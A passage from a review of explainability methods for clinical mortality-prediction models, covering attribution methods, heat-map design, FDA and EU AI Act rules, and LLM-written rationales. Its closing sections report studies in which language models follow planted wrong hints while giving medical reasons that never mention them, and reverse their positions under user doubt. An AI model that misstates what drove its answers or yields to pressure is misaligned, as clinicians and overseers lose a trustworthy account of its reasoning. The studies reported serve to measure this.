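Lovelace and colleagues judged the clouds clinically meaningful. Among the patients at highest risk, the most prominent phrases concerned end-of-life care, followed by cancer, severe liver disease and atrial fibrillation. One patient's cloud featured "cmo", short for "comfort measures only", meaning the team had stopped trying to prolong life. The researchers acknowledged that this case was obvious. The prediction in this case also only repeats the doctors' own judgment. The researchers reviewed the clouds informally themselves and assessed only whether they were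 plausible.

*Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text* (Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz, 2020) highlighted whole sentences. Its hierarchical model computes a representation of each sentence, adjusts each representation using the others, and then gives each sentence a single attention weight. The model reached an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting death in intensive care. The display showed only sentences with above-average weight, up to a tenth of the record and at most 20 sentences. The adjustment step brings back the mixing problem at the sentence level, because a sentence's representation can include information from other sentences.

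They also proposed a way to test whether such a display is usable and tried it with an expert physician. In the labeling task, the physician saw the selected sentences one at a time and, after each, either predicted the outcome or asked for the next. In the rating task, the physician saw the model's prediction and judged whether each sentence helped explain it.

| Test on mortality | Patients who died | Survivors | Overall |
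|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling: correct predictions by the physician | 69.2% | 96.3% | 82.7% |
| Rating: sentences judged helpful | 61.7% | 82.7% | 72.2% |

The physician needed only about four sentences to reach a correct prediction, so the weights picked out informative text. The physician's predictions were much less accurate for patients who died, and the physician commented that the same poor condition can lead to opposite outcomes depending on what else is wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore suggested highlighting sentences within the full note instead of showing them alone.

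The protocol was a real improvement on inspecting word clouds, but Feng and colleagues did not include a comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so it is unclear how much of the 82.7% is due to attention. They also used only patients for whom the model was right, so the test can't show whether the sentences would have helped the physician notice an error.

Both models are now mainly of historical interest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that developers who want a faithful measure of each word's importance should use methods designed for that purpose instead of attention. Newer language models have also made attention harder to display. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) describes a model for predicting hospital readmission that has 144 attention mechanisms, and illustrates its explanations with just one of them. Choosing another would give a different highlight. The survey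 *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still considered the debate unlikely to end soon, but developers of risk models don't have to wait, because gradients measure each word's effect on the output directly.

### Gradients and where they fail

The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the predicted risk with respect to one of these numbers is the rate at which the risk changes when that number changes slightly. A common method multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results to get one attribution per token, which can be positive or negative. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the tokens.

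The weakness of gradients is that they describe only what happens very close to the actual note. Take the earlier note with two mentions of "unresponsive", either of which is enough to raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.60. To compute a gradient, we need to define the risk for partial mentions as well. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strength of each mention, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 0.20 + 0.40 \times \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

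In the actual note both are 1. Weakening either mention slightly leaves their sum above 1 and the risk at 0.60, so both gradients are zero. The method therefore misses the finding, as deleting one mention does. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever a patient has so many signs of severe illness that the estimate is close to 1 and no single word can change it much.

### Integrated gradients

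Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

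Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

In the example, the baseline is a note with neither mention, so both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. Until the halfway point, their sum is below 1 and each gradient is 0.40. After that, the risk stays at 0.60 and each gradient is 0. Each gradient therefore averages 0.20, which gives each mention an attribution of 0.20.

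The two add up to 0.40, the full difference between the actual note and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for almost any neural network. Software approximates the integral by computing gradients, usually at 20 to 300 points, and developers can check the approximation by adding up the attributions. If the sum doesn't match the full difference, the software needs more points. Even 300 is far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000 model runs, and the method doesn't sample randomly, so the highlights are the same every time.

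Copied text remains a problem because the copies split the credit. With five mentions of "unresponsive", the risk levels off a fifth of the way along the path, and each mention gets only 0.08. Shapley values also give each mention 0.08, but the two methods can differ. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

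They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four revised sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy. A developer can reasonably prefer integrated gradients for these properties, but none of them determines which baseline to use.

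### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which solves the same problem. It also compares the input with a neutral one, called the reference, but skips the points in between. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the actual input, and records how much each unit's value changes. It then works backward from the output, dividing each unit's change among the units that feed into it.

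In the two-mention example, the sum x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 in the reference to 2 in the actual note, and the risk rises by 0.40, or 0.20 per unit. Each mention adds one unit to the sum, so DeepLIFT assigns each 0.20, the same as integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass to compute this, while integrated gradients need at least 20.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that this shortcut can make DeepLIFT give different attributions to two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible input but do the arithmetic in a different order. They also show that integrated gradients always gives such networks the same attributions. A hospital using DeepLIFT could therefore see the highlights change after a software update that left every prediction the same. Shrikumar and colleagues counter that integrated gradients can itself be highly misleading, and they offer a second version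 of DeepLIFT that handles positive and negative contributions separately. They tested DeepLIFT on images of handwritten digits and simulated DNA, not on clinical text.

### How the reference changes the answer

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both explain a prediction by comparing the patient's note with another input, so the attributions depend on which input is used for comparison. For example, an invented model might start at a risk of 0.05, add 0.20 if the note mentions a ventilator and add 0.10 if it mentions kidney failure. A note that mentions both would get a risk of 0.35. The two methods agree exactly for a model this simple.

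| Reference | Risk for the reference | "Ventilator" | "Kidney failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank note | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unit average (60% on a ventilator, 20% with kidney failure) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Patient on a ventilator with healthy kidneys | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |

With a blank reference, the ventilator is the main reason for the estimate. With the third reference, it contributes nothing, because the comparison patient is on one too. All three rows correctly describe the same model and patient. An intensive care physician, most of whose patients may be on ventilators, would probably find the second or third reference more useful, but couldn't tell from the colors which one the developer had chosen.

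A reference with real content can also produce attributions for words that aren't in the note. If the patient's kidneys were healthy, using the unit average as the reference would give "kidney failure" an attribution of −0.02, but the note would have no such phrase to highlight.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise developers to ask what they want to measure differences against, and sometimes to use several references. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output, and for text they use an embedding made entirely of zeros. They admit that this doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Developers have to check whether a mortality model gives such an input a near-zero risk. If the baseline risk were 0.15, the highlights would not explain that 0.15 of the patient's estimated risk.

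### First the source, then the phrase

The late-2025 system by Bakumenko and colleagues uses integrated gradients on notes, but begins with a broader question: did the estimate come mainly from the vital signs or from the text? A logistic regression combines the estimates from the system's vital-signs model and its notes model. For each source i, it takes the standardized log-odds z_i, multiplies them by a learned weight w_i, and adds the results to a constant:

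$$\text{log-odds of death} = b + w_{\text{vitals}} z_{\text{vitals}} + w_{\text{notes}} z_{\text{notes}}$$

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{|w_i z_i|}{|w_{\text{vitals}} z_{\text{vitals}}| + |w_{\text{notes}} z_{\text{notes}}|}$$

Because the last step is a simple sum, this breakdown is exact, unlike an attribution that approximates a complicated network. But the shares don't show whether each contribution raised or lowered the risk. If vital signs contribute +0.9 and notes −0.6, the shares are 60% and 40%, the same as if both had raised the risk. A clinician can't tell these cases apart from the percentages alone, but can do so using each model's own estimate and the full equation, which the system also reports.

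The shares also depend on a reference point, because standardizing sets each source's zero at its average among the patients used to fit the combination. A patient whose notes give an average estimate would have a notes share of 0%, even if that average were reassuringly low and the clinician considered it important.

In the 2,448 test patients, the median share was about 63% for vital signs and 37% for notes, and one source rarely exceeded 80%. For 16.1% of patients, one model estimated a risk above 50% and the other below it, and 27.9% of those patients died. Bakumenko and colleagues consider explanations most useful in these conflicts. The notes model gave the higher estimate in 360 of the 394 conflicts. The combination used that model's original, overconfident outputs, so many of the conflicts probably reflect poor risk calibration more than conflicting evidence in the notes and vital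 signs.

Once clinicians know which source dominated, they can look at the details within it. For vital signs, integrated gradients show which measurements and hours mattered, such as a long period of low blood pressure. For notes, the method uses 25 steps from a baseline of padding, the filler token that extends short documents to a fixed length. The software then joins word fragments and attaches negations to the next word, so that "no insulin" stays together. It lists the phrases that most raised or lowered the risk and includes some surrounding text for the strongest.

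Both baselines are questionable. The study excluded patients without notes, so the notes model was never trained for this task on a document consisting only of padding, and its output for that baseline may mean little. The baseline for vital signs is all zeros, which is meant to represent missing measurements, but after standardization zero is also the average value of each numeric measurement.

The marked phrases explain only the notes model's estimate, not the final one. If the notes have a 20% share, even the most strongly marked phrase may have had little influence on the number at the top of the screen. Bakumenko and colleagues tested the system's accuracy, risk calibration and performance with one source missing. They did not test whether the marked phrases were faithful to the notes model, and they did not show the phrases to clinicians.

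## Turning scores into a marked-up note for bedside use

The methods described so far all produce a score for each token, word or block of text. To turn these scores into colored passages in the note a clinician sees, a developer decides how to combine them, which to show and what the colors mean. Each decision can change what the clinician concludes, even though the risk model and its attributions stay the same.

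In *ISeeU2*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020) describe a mortality display in enough detail to follow these decisions. Their model, also called ISeeU2, predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of nursing notes. They trained it on 16,970 MIMIC-III patients who stayed longer than 48 hours, 9.8% of whom died. Its AUROC was 0.863 in cross-validation, with no separate test set. A version limited to the first 24 hours reached 0.816, compared with 0.745 for the severity score SAPS-II.

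With a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, the model flagged 72% of the patients who died and 17% of those who survived. Survivors outnumbered deaths by about nine to one, so clinicians who opened the flagged patients' notes would find roughly two patients who survived for every one who died.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Many language models split uncommon words into several tokens, so the software first has to combine token scores into word scores. Suppose a model splits "norepinephrine" into five pieces with an attribution of 0.03 each, and keeps "sick" whole with an attribution of 0.06. Adding the pieces gives the drug 0.15, well above "sick", while averaging them gives it 0.03, only half as much. Averaging therefore lowers the scores of long medical terms, which models tend to split most. With Shapley values and integrated gradients, adding also ensures that the word scores still sum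 to the prediction's full difference from the baseline.

ISeeU2 avoids this step because it takes whole words as input, but its vocabulary is limited to the 100,000 most frequent ones. Such a model treats "vanc" and "vancomycin" as unrelated words, as it does "melena" and the misspelling "melana", so each can get its own color. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez warn that misspellings may make the explanations counterintuitive.

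Software can spell out abbreviations for the reader, but it should do so only after scoring. If it replaces "vanc" with "vancomycin" before running the model, the attributions apply to a note that the model would not normally receive.

### Why "melena" was blue

ISeeU2 shows the most influential words for a patient in two word clouds, one for survival and one for death. It also displays the note as a heat map, with words that favored death in red, words that favored survival in blue and words that mattered little in gray.

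In one patient's word clouds, "melena" appeared among the words favoring survival, even though melena, black and tarry stool caused by bleeding in the upper gut, is a bad sign. The heat map showed why this might be reasonable, because the nurse had written "wo melena", meaning "without melena", and the word cloud had left out the "wo".

The network examines five words at a time, so it could have learned that the two words together are reassuring. DeepLIFT, the attribution method, would then assign part of that effect to "melena". Alternatively, nurses may mention melena mostly to rule it out, and the model may have learned to associate the word itself with survival. In that case, the word would also lower the estimated risk of death for a patient who is bleeding.

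Deleting "wo" and running the model again would help distinguish the two explanations. If the estimate rose and "melena" turned red, the model was using the negation. If "melena" stayed blue, clinicians would have good reason to distrust the model's estimates for patients with bleeding. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez do not report such a test, so clinicians can make sense of the blue mark but can't tell from the heat map whether the model used the negation.

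Among the other marks on the same patient's notes, the researchers found those on a positive test for blood in the stool intuitive. They thought the model had wrongly marked "clots" in a passage about suctioning large blood clots, and "pt", short for "patient", in a reminder to keep the family informed. They suggest such marks may be statistical flukes. This patient was in the training set, so the model had already learned from the outcome.

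### What smoothing does

Neighboring words in a heat map often have very different scores, which makes the highlighting look scattered. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez therefore added a smoothing filter that replaces each word's score with a weighted average of its own score and those of nearby words. The word's own score has a weight of 0.4, the words on either side have 0.2 each, and the words two places away have 0.1 each.

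$$\tilde{s}_i = 0.1\,s_{i-2} + 0.2\,s_{i-1} + 0.4\,s_i + 0.2\,s_{i+1} + 0.1\,s_{i+2}$$

An invented note reads "abdomen soft, no melena, slept well". A positive score means that a word raises the predicted risk. In this example, "no" scores −1, "melena" scores +1 and the other words score 0.

| Word | Original score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| abdomen | 0 | −0.1 |
| soft | 0 | −0.1 |
| no | −1 | −0.2 |
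| melena | +1 | +0.2 |
| slept | 0 | +0.1 |
| well | 0 | +0.1 |

The two words that mattered have lost four-fifths of their strength because each partly cancels the other. The filter has also added some color to all four words that didn't matter. "Slept well" is now pale red, which looks like a mistake because it implies that sleeping well raised the patient's risk of death. "Abdomen soft" is pale blue, also because of the filter, but a clinician would find that mark sensible because a soft abdomen is reassuring.

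The researchers smoothed the scores to fade out weak ones that were probably noise and to take account of the words around each one. The filter's weights add up to 1, so it spreads each score over nearby words without changing the total, apart from small losses at the two ends of the text. But smoothing also weakens isolated high scores. If "comatose" has a score of 1 and its neighbors have scores of 0, its smoothed score is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove it from the display.

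The filter also crosses sentence boundaries, because the software does not detect sentences. The last word of one sentence can affect the highlighting of the first words of the next, even if they concern a different organ. The smoothed display is easier to read than the original but represents the model less exactly. A developer could keep the smoothed display and show a word's original score when the clinician points to it.

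### The score of empty space

ISeeU2 takes exactly 500 words as input. It cuts words from the beginning of a patient's notes if they are too long and adds padding there if they are too short. The padding also receives attributions, which provided information that marks on words could not.

Most of the padding pushed the prediction toward survival. Patients who died had longer notes, averaging 1,431 words against 1,233 for survivors. Shorter notes need more padding, so Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez concluded that the model was using short length as a sign of survival. This fits their data, but they did not test it by changing a note's length and rerunning the model.

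The model could use padding to detect that a record had fewer than 500 words, but records of 1,000 and 5,000 words both filled the whole input. Half of the patients had records of at least 952 words, and most of those records probably had no padding, even after the software removed common words such as "the".

The discovery also depended on DeepLIFT's reference, for which the researchers used the average of the word embeddings. Padding differs from that average, so it could receive a score. Bakumenko and colleagues' system uses padding as the baseline for integrated gradients, so padding never differs from the baseline and always gets a score of zero. Such a model could use the same shortcut, and the padding's scores would not show it.

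ISeeU2's heat map prints the padding as asterisks. They are the only visible sign that length affected the estimate, though a developer preparing a hospital display might want to remove them because they aren't part of the note. A short line beside the note, such as "The brief record lowered the estimate", would show the effect more clearly.

### Text the model never received

The notes in the ISeeU2 study averaged 1,253 words, so the 500-word limit often removed a large part of the record. The limit cut text from the beginning, where a nurse may have described how the patient arrived. If the display leaves that text unmarked, a clinician will assume that the model processed it and scored it as unimportant. Giving the removed text a different background, or drawing a line where the model's input began, would prevent this misunderstanding.

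Joining several kinds of notes adds another complication. Ruan and colleagues put a label such as "Nursing:" before each text, then joined nursing, physician and radiology notes into one document and cut it to 512 tokens. How much of each type remains depends on the order in which the software joins them. A patient with long nursing notes might have no radiology report left in the input. The added labels can also receive attributions, although no clinician wrote them, so the display has to show the labels or leave out part of the explanation.

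When copied text repeats a finding, the display can combine the copies into one mark and add their scores. For example, five mentions of "unresponsive" that score 0.08 each become one mark with a score of 0.40 and a note that the finding appears five times. This works only for methods whose scores add up to the whole effect, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values.

### Where to stop coloring

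Almost every word has some attribution, so the developer needs a rule for leaving most words unmarked. For example, a patient's estimate might be 0.43 above the baseline, with three phrases contributing 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and another 60 words contributing 0.003 each.

| Rule | What the clinician sees | Share of the 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.10 | One phrase | 28% |
| Scores above 0.04 | Three phrases | 58% |
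| The ten highest scores | Three phrases and seven nearly irrelevant words | 63% |

All of these rules are acceptable, but each gives a different impression. The last one always marks ten items, even in a note that hardly affected the estimate. The first two can leave a note unmarked when the model relied on many small signs. None of them shows the clinician that the unmarked words together contributed 0.18, more than the strongest phrase. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez do not report the cutoff they used between colored and gray words.

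The color scale causes a similar problem. If the software gives the strongest word in each note the darkest red, the note of a patient with a 2% risk can look as alarming as that of a patient with a 60% risk. Using the same scale for every patient avoids this but leaves many notes pale or blank. The shared scale is still more informative for clinicians deciding which patient to see first.

When a display uses two colors, grouping words can also hide opposing effects. In "still intubated but following commands", the first half might add 0.15 to the estimate and the second half might subtract 0.14. A display that colors whole sentences would add these up to 0.01 and leave the sentence unmarked, so the clinician would miss strong reasons for both concern and hope. Coloring smaller groups of words shows both effects but loses the context needed to interpret "wo melena".

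### Phrases as a compromise

Two systems from 2025 use phrases to avoid this problem. Bakumenko and colleagues score every token, then group the tokens into a list of phrases. In TT-XAI, which predicts length of stay instead of death, Miok and colleagues choose the phrases first and score only the words in them.

Scoring the text before grouping it into phrases is safer for finding faults in a mortality model. If the model relies on a stock phrase or a punctuation mark, that text still gets a score and can appear in the list, whereas choosing the phrases first can hide it.

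Both approaches handle negation only partly. Bakumenko and colleagues' rule attaches "no" to the next word, which keeps "no melena" together but splits "no signs of melena" into "no signs" and "melena". It also misses the abbreviation "wo" unless someone has added it to the list of negations, and nurses can write "denies melena" or "melena: none" instead. TT-XAI can lose "no" before scoring begins.

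Joining "no" and "melena" into one phrase also gives a different result from smoothing their scores. If the scores are −1 and +1, the joined phrase scores 0 and gets no color, which accurately describes its combined contribution. In the heat map without smoothing, one word is strong blue and the other strong red. With smoothing, they are pale blue and pale red, and the neighboring words are tinted. A clinician could reasonably draw a different conclusion from each display, though all three come from the same attributions.

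A list of phrases is faster to read than a colored note of 1,000 words. But the "melena" example shows why each phrase should link back to its place in the note. The clinician also needs the date of the entry, since a phrase from the first night may describe a problem the team has already treated.

### What US guidance expects a clinician to see

In the United States, the rules depend first on whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued it on January 29, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the law's criteria in other ways.

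To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. For this, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the intended users and patients
- the information the software takes as input, and how good that information needs to be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, and on which patients
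- relevant details about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

Highlights can contribute only to the last of these. Most of the list concerns the model as a whole, and highlighting one patient's note can't show a clinician whether the training data resemble the patients on her unit. The item about missing inputs also seems to apply to notes that exceed the model's limit. If the model received only the last 500 words, the clinician needs to be able to see that on the display.

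In one example, the FDA comes close to requiring something like attributions. The software analyzes a patient's record, including a mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. The FDA considers it a device partly because clinicians can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. Highlights could show clinicians these variables, but only if the highlights are faithful, and in the guidance, the FDA doesn't ask developers to test that.

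Many bedside mortality models would be devices even if their predictions were well explained. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. For example, the agency still oversees software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning.

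A model that reads notes to suggest palliative care referrals is more like the first example, and one that summons a rapid-response team is more like the second. Adding vital signs can also disqualify a system. The FDA treats software that analyzes hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as a device, partly because repeated measurements form a "pattern". Bakumenko and colleagues' model, which combines notes with 48 hours of vital signs, would probably count as a device for the same reason.

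The FDA has changed how it treats time pressure since its previous guidance in 2022. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software makes. The agency now also considers time pressure when judging whether a clinician can review the software's reasons. The current guidance does not specify what the clinician must see when the software is a device.

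### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, these include AI systems that are themselves medical devices and need a third-party conformity assessment.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires such a system to be transparent enough for deployers like hospitals to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any technical means of explaining the output. *Article 14*, also published by the Commission, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it.

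Neither article mentions highlights or requires an explanation of each prediction. A hospital could argue that a well-calibrated probability with clear instructions is enough. But misleading highlights would make it harder for clinicians to interpret the output correctly, and Article 14 is meant to ensure that they can. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

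Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, patients significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system have a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, so it would often not apply to medical devices, most of which are high-risk under Annex I instead. However, Annex III includes emergency patient triage, which could cover a risk model used in an emergency department.

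None of these duties applies to mortality models yet. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties are now due to apply on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific law already contains similar ones.

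The duties may never apply to medical devices in this form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the EU's device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* says the reform would remove AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the original proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and certification companies with a commercial interest in independent checks, warned that the AI Act exemptions could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, so developers designing a display today can't be sure which European rules the display will have to meet in 2028.

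## Reasons and quoted evidence written by language models

A highlight shows a clinician where to look, but not why the passage matters. Many newer systems have a language model write a free-text rationale, which gives the reasons in sentences and often quotes the record. For the invented nursing note described earlier, with its estimate of 34%, the rationale might read: "She is at high risk because she is 'difficult to rouse' and her pneumonia is getting worse."

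That reasoning is medically sound, but how much it reveals about the 34% depends on how the system produced it. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions or structured data such as vital signs, and only a little comes from clinical notes.

### Three origins for the same sentence

One language model may produce both the risk estimate and the reasons for it, so the reasons at least come from the model that made the prediction. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the estimate, because the model computes it from text that includes them. Reasons written afterward can't have influenced the estimate, although the same passages in the note may have shaped both. In either case, nothing ensures that the reasons include what most affected the estimate.

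Alternatively, a separate risk model makes the estimate, and the language model receives only the note and the predicted outcome. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, for example, UmlsBERT predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes, and GPT-4 wrote rationales, which clinicians found easier to understand than other explanations. Because the language model has no information about how the risk model works, it can only explain why a patient like this might die. If the risk model had relied on the length of the note, the rationale could still be about pneumonia. The rationale may remind a clinician of real dangers, but it could reveal a shortcut like this only by chance.

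A language model can also turn attributions that software has computed from the risk model into prose. The prose can be at most as faithful to the risk model as the attributions are. It is also the easiest kind of generated explanation to check, because the developer can compare it with the list of attributions. The main danger is that the language model adds claims the attributions don't support. Given a high attribution for "worsening opacification", it may write that poor gas exchange is straining the heart. The attribution shows only that the phrase raised the risk estimate, and the mechanism comes from the language model's general medical knowledge.

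Language models readily repeat feature attributions given in their prompts. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked a language model to predict acute kidney injury for 300 patients from structured MIMIC-IV data and to list the five features that mattered most. They computed attributions for a conventional model, XGBoost, on the same patients. When they added XGBoost's top five features to the prompt, the overlap between the two models' lists rose from 0.145 to 0.658, where 1 means identical lists. The language model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

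That result is reassuring for a system that only rewrites attributions, although the language model still ranked a different feature first for 62% of patients. The prompt asked for the model's own ranking, so asking it to copy the list would probably work better. The result is worrying for a model that explains its own predictions, because its stated reasons changed a great deal while its accuracy hardly changed.

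### What a quotation proves

Software can check a quotation by searching the note for the exact words. This catches invented quotations, but a match shows only that the passage exists. A seriously ill patient's record contains dozens of true statements that would justify a high estimate, and a language model can quote any of them. To find out whether a passage influenced the score, someone has to remove or change it and run the model again.

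Even an exact quotation can mislead about the patient if it leaves out a "no" or comes from an outdated entry.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much single facts affect language models' predictions of death in hospital. The researchers took 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, made from the parts of discharge summaries that describe the patient on arrival, and changed one fact at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120. Across eight models, these changes flipped the predicted outcome in an average of 4.4% of cases with full notes, and in 21.9% when the researchers reduced each note to a short template with only demographic details and vital signs. The predicted risk moved in the clinically expected direction 67% of the time with full notes and 88% with templates.

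The researchers didn't ask for rationales, but a heart rate of 120 is the kind of finding a model would quote in one. A small effect may be appropriate, since the rest of a full note may matter more. But a clinician who reads the quotation can't tell how much, if at all, the heart rate affected the prediction.

### Redacting the quoted evidence

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used 100 medical licensing exam questions instead of notes. They asked three commercial models from 2025 to answer each question in up to five steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. In a separate experiment, they added a sometimes incorrect hint, such as "The correct answer is option B".

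| Model | Correct on the original questions | Change after redaction | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | −2 points | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | −1 point | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | −5 points | 85% | Almost never |

Only about 10% of the redactions changed the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated steps often don't drive the prediction. This is probably true of some steps, but the test can't show how many. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may use a clue and still reach the same answer without it, as with the two mentions of "unresponsive". The test also counts only changed answers, so a redaction that lowered the probability of the chosen answer from 95% to 60% would count as having no effect. The researchers describe their result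 as a lower bound on the influence of the steps.

They also report that redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and they treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT-5, the two rates differed by 28 percentage points, but the model had answered only eight questions wrongly, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. Its overall accuracy fell because redaction made more answers wrong than it corrected.

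The hints provide much stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 points, yet two of the three models almost never mentioned them and gave medical reasons instead. The third model, Claude, mentioned the wrong hint about half the time but followed it as often as the others did. The software that searched for these mentions may have missed subtle ones.

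Clinical notes also contain hints, such as a colleague's "poor prognosis" or a planned family meeting. These could raise a language model's estimate of the risk of death even if its rationale cites only blood pressure and breathing. Afolabi and colleagues didn't test notes, but a developer could add such a phrase to a real note and, if the estimate rises, check whether the rationale mentions the phrase.

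### Explaining someone else's estimate

A language model's explanation of another model's prediction can be compared with the predicting model's attributions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, using structured data from eICU, a multi-hospital intensive care database. An XGBoost model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.855. A small language model then received the patient's values and the predicted probability, and wrote an explanation either in one step or in four: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible causes and writing the result.

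The researchers used the Jaccard index to compare the explanations with the three features that had the largest Shapley-based attributions. The index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two lists. Two lists of three with one feature in common would score 0.2.

| Measure (14 patients) | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the model's top three features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
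| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

Half of the explanations written in one step mentioned none of XGBoost's top three features. The pipeline's explanations referred to guidelines far more often and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but they overlapped even less with the features behind the estimate. The difference between the two designs is uncertain because the test had only 14 patients and automated scoring. The low overlap in both is easier to believe, because neither design gave the language model any information about which features XGBoost had used.

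The language model and XGBoost received slightly different data. Zhu and colleagues removed implausible values, such as a mean blood pressure below 20, from the language model's inputs but not from XGBoost's. If a faulty reading had caused a high estimate, the language model's explanation couldn't have mentioned it, though a clinician would particularly want to know about that error.

*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* examines what happens when the user questions such an explanation. The researchers prompted language models to explain predictions of in-hospital death based on MIMIC-III data and to say whether they agreed, then expressed doubt. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason at length were more stable, but the improvement was limited.

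Expressing doubt adds no information about the patient and doesn't change the risk model, so if the language model then reverses its position, the clinician learns only how it responds to doubt. The study also found that the language models relied heavily on the risk model's output rather than on the true outcome. An explanation of a wrong estimate will therefore tend to support it, and a clinician shouldn't count the language model's agreement as a second opinion. Persuasive prose could make this worse. DHInsights (2026) reports a study of skin images in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

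### When writing reasons changes the risk

Asking a model for reasons can also change its estimate. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) showed this using structured measurements from 3,228 MIMIC-III patients. When the large language model gpt-oss-120b answered directly whether a patient would die, its probabilities varied widely. When it wrote its reasons first, it gave one outcome a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. Such estimates don't help clinicians decide which of several sick patients to see first.

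The wording of the rationales was partly the cause. About 72% of them ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the model's answer then repeated. They also tended to cite evidence for only one outcome.

Jang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, TRIAGE, to write one rationale for survival and another for death, with no verdict after them. The model then outputs a single token for the outcome. The risk comes from the scores ℓ that it gives the two possible tokens:

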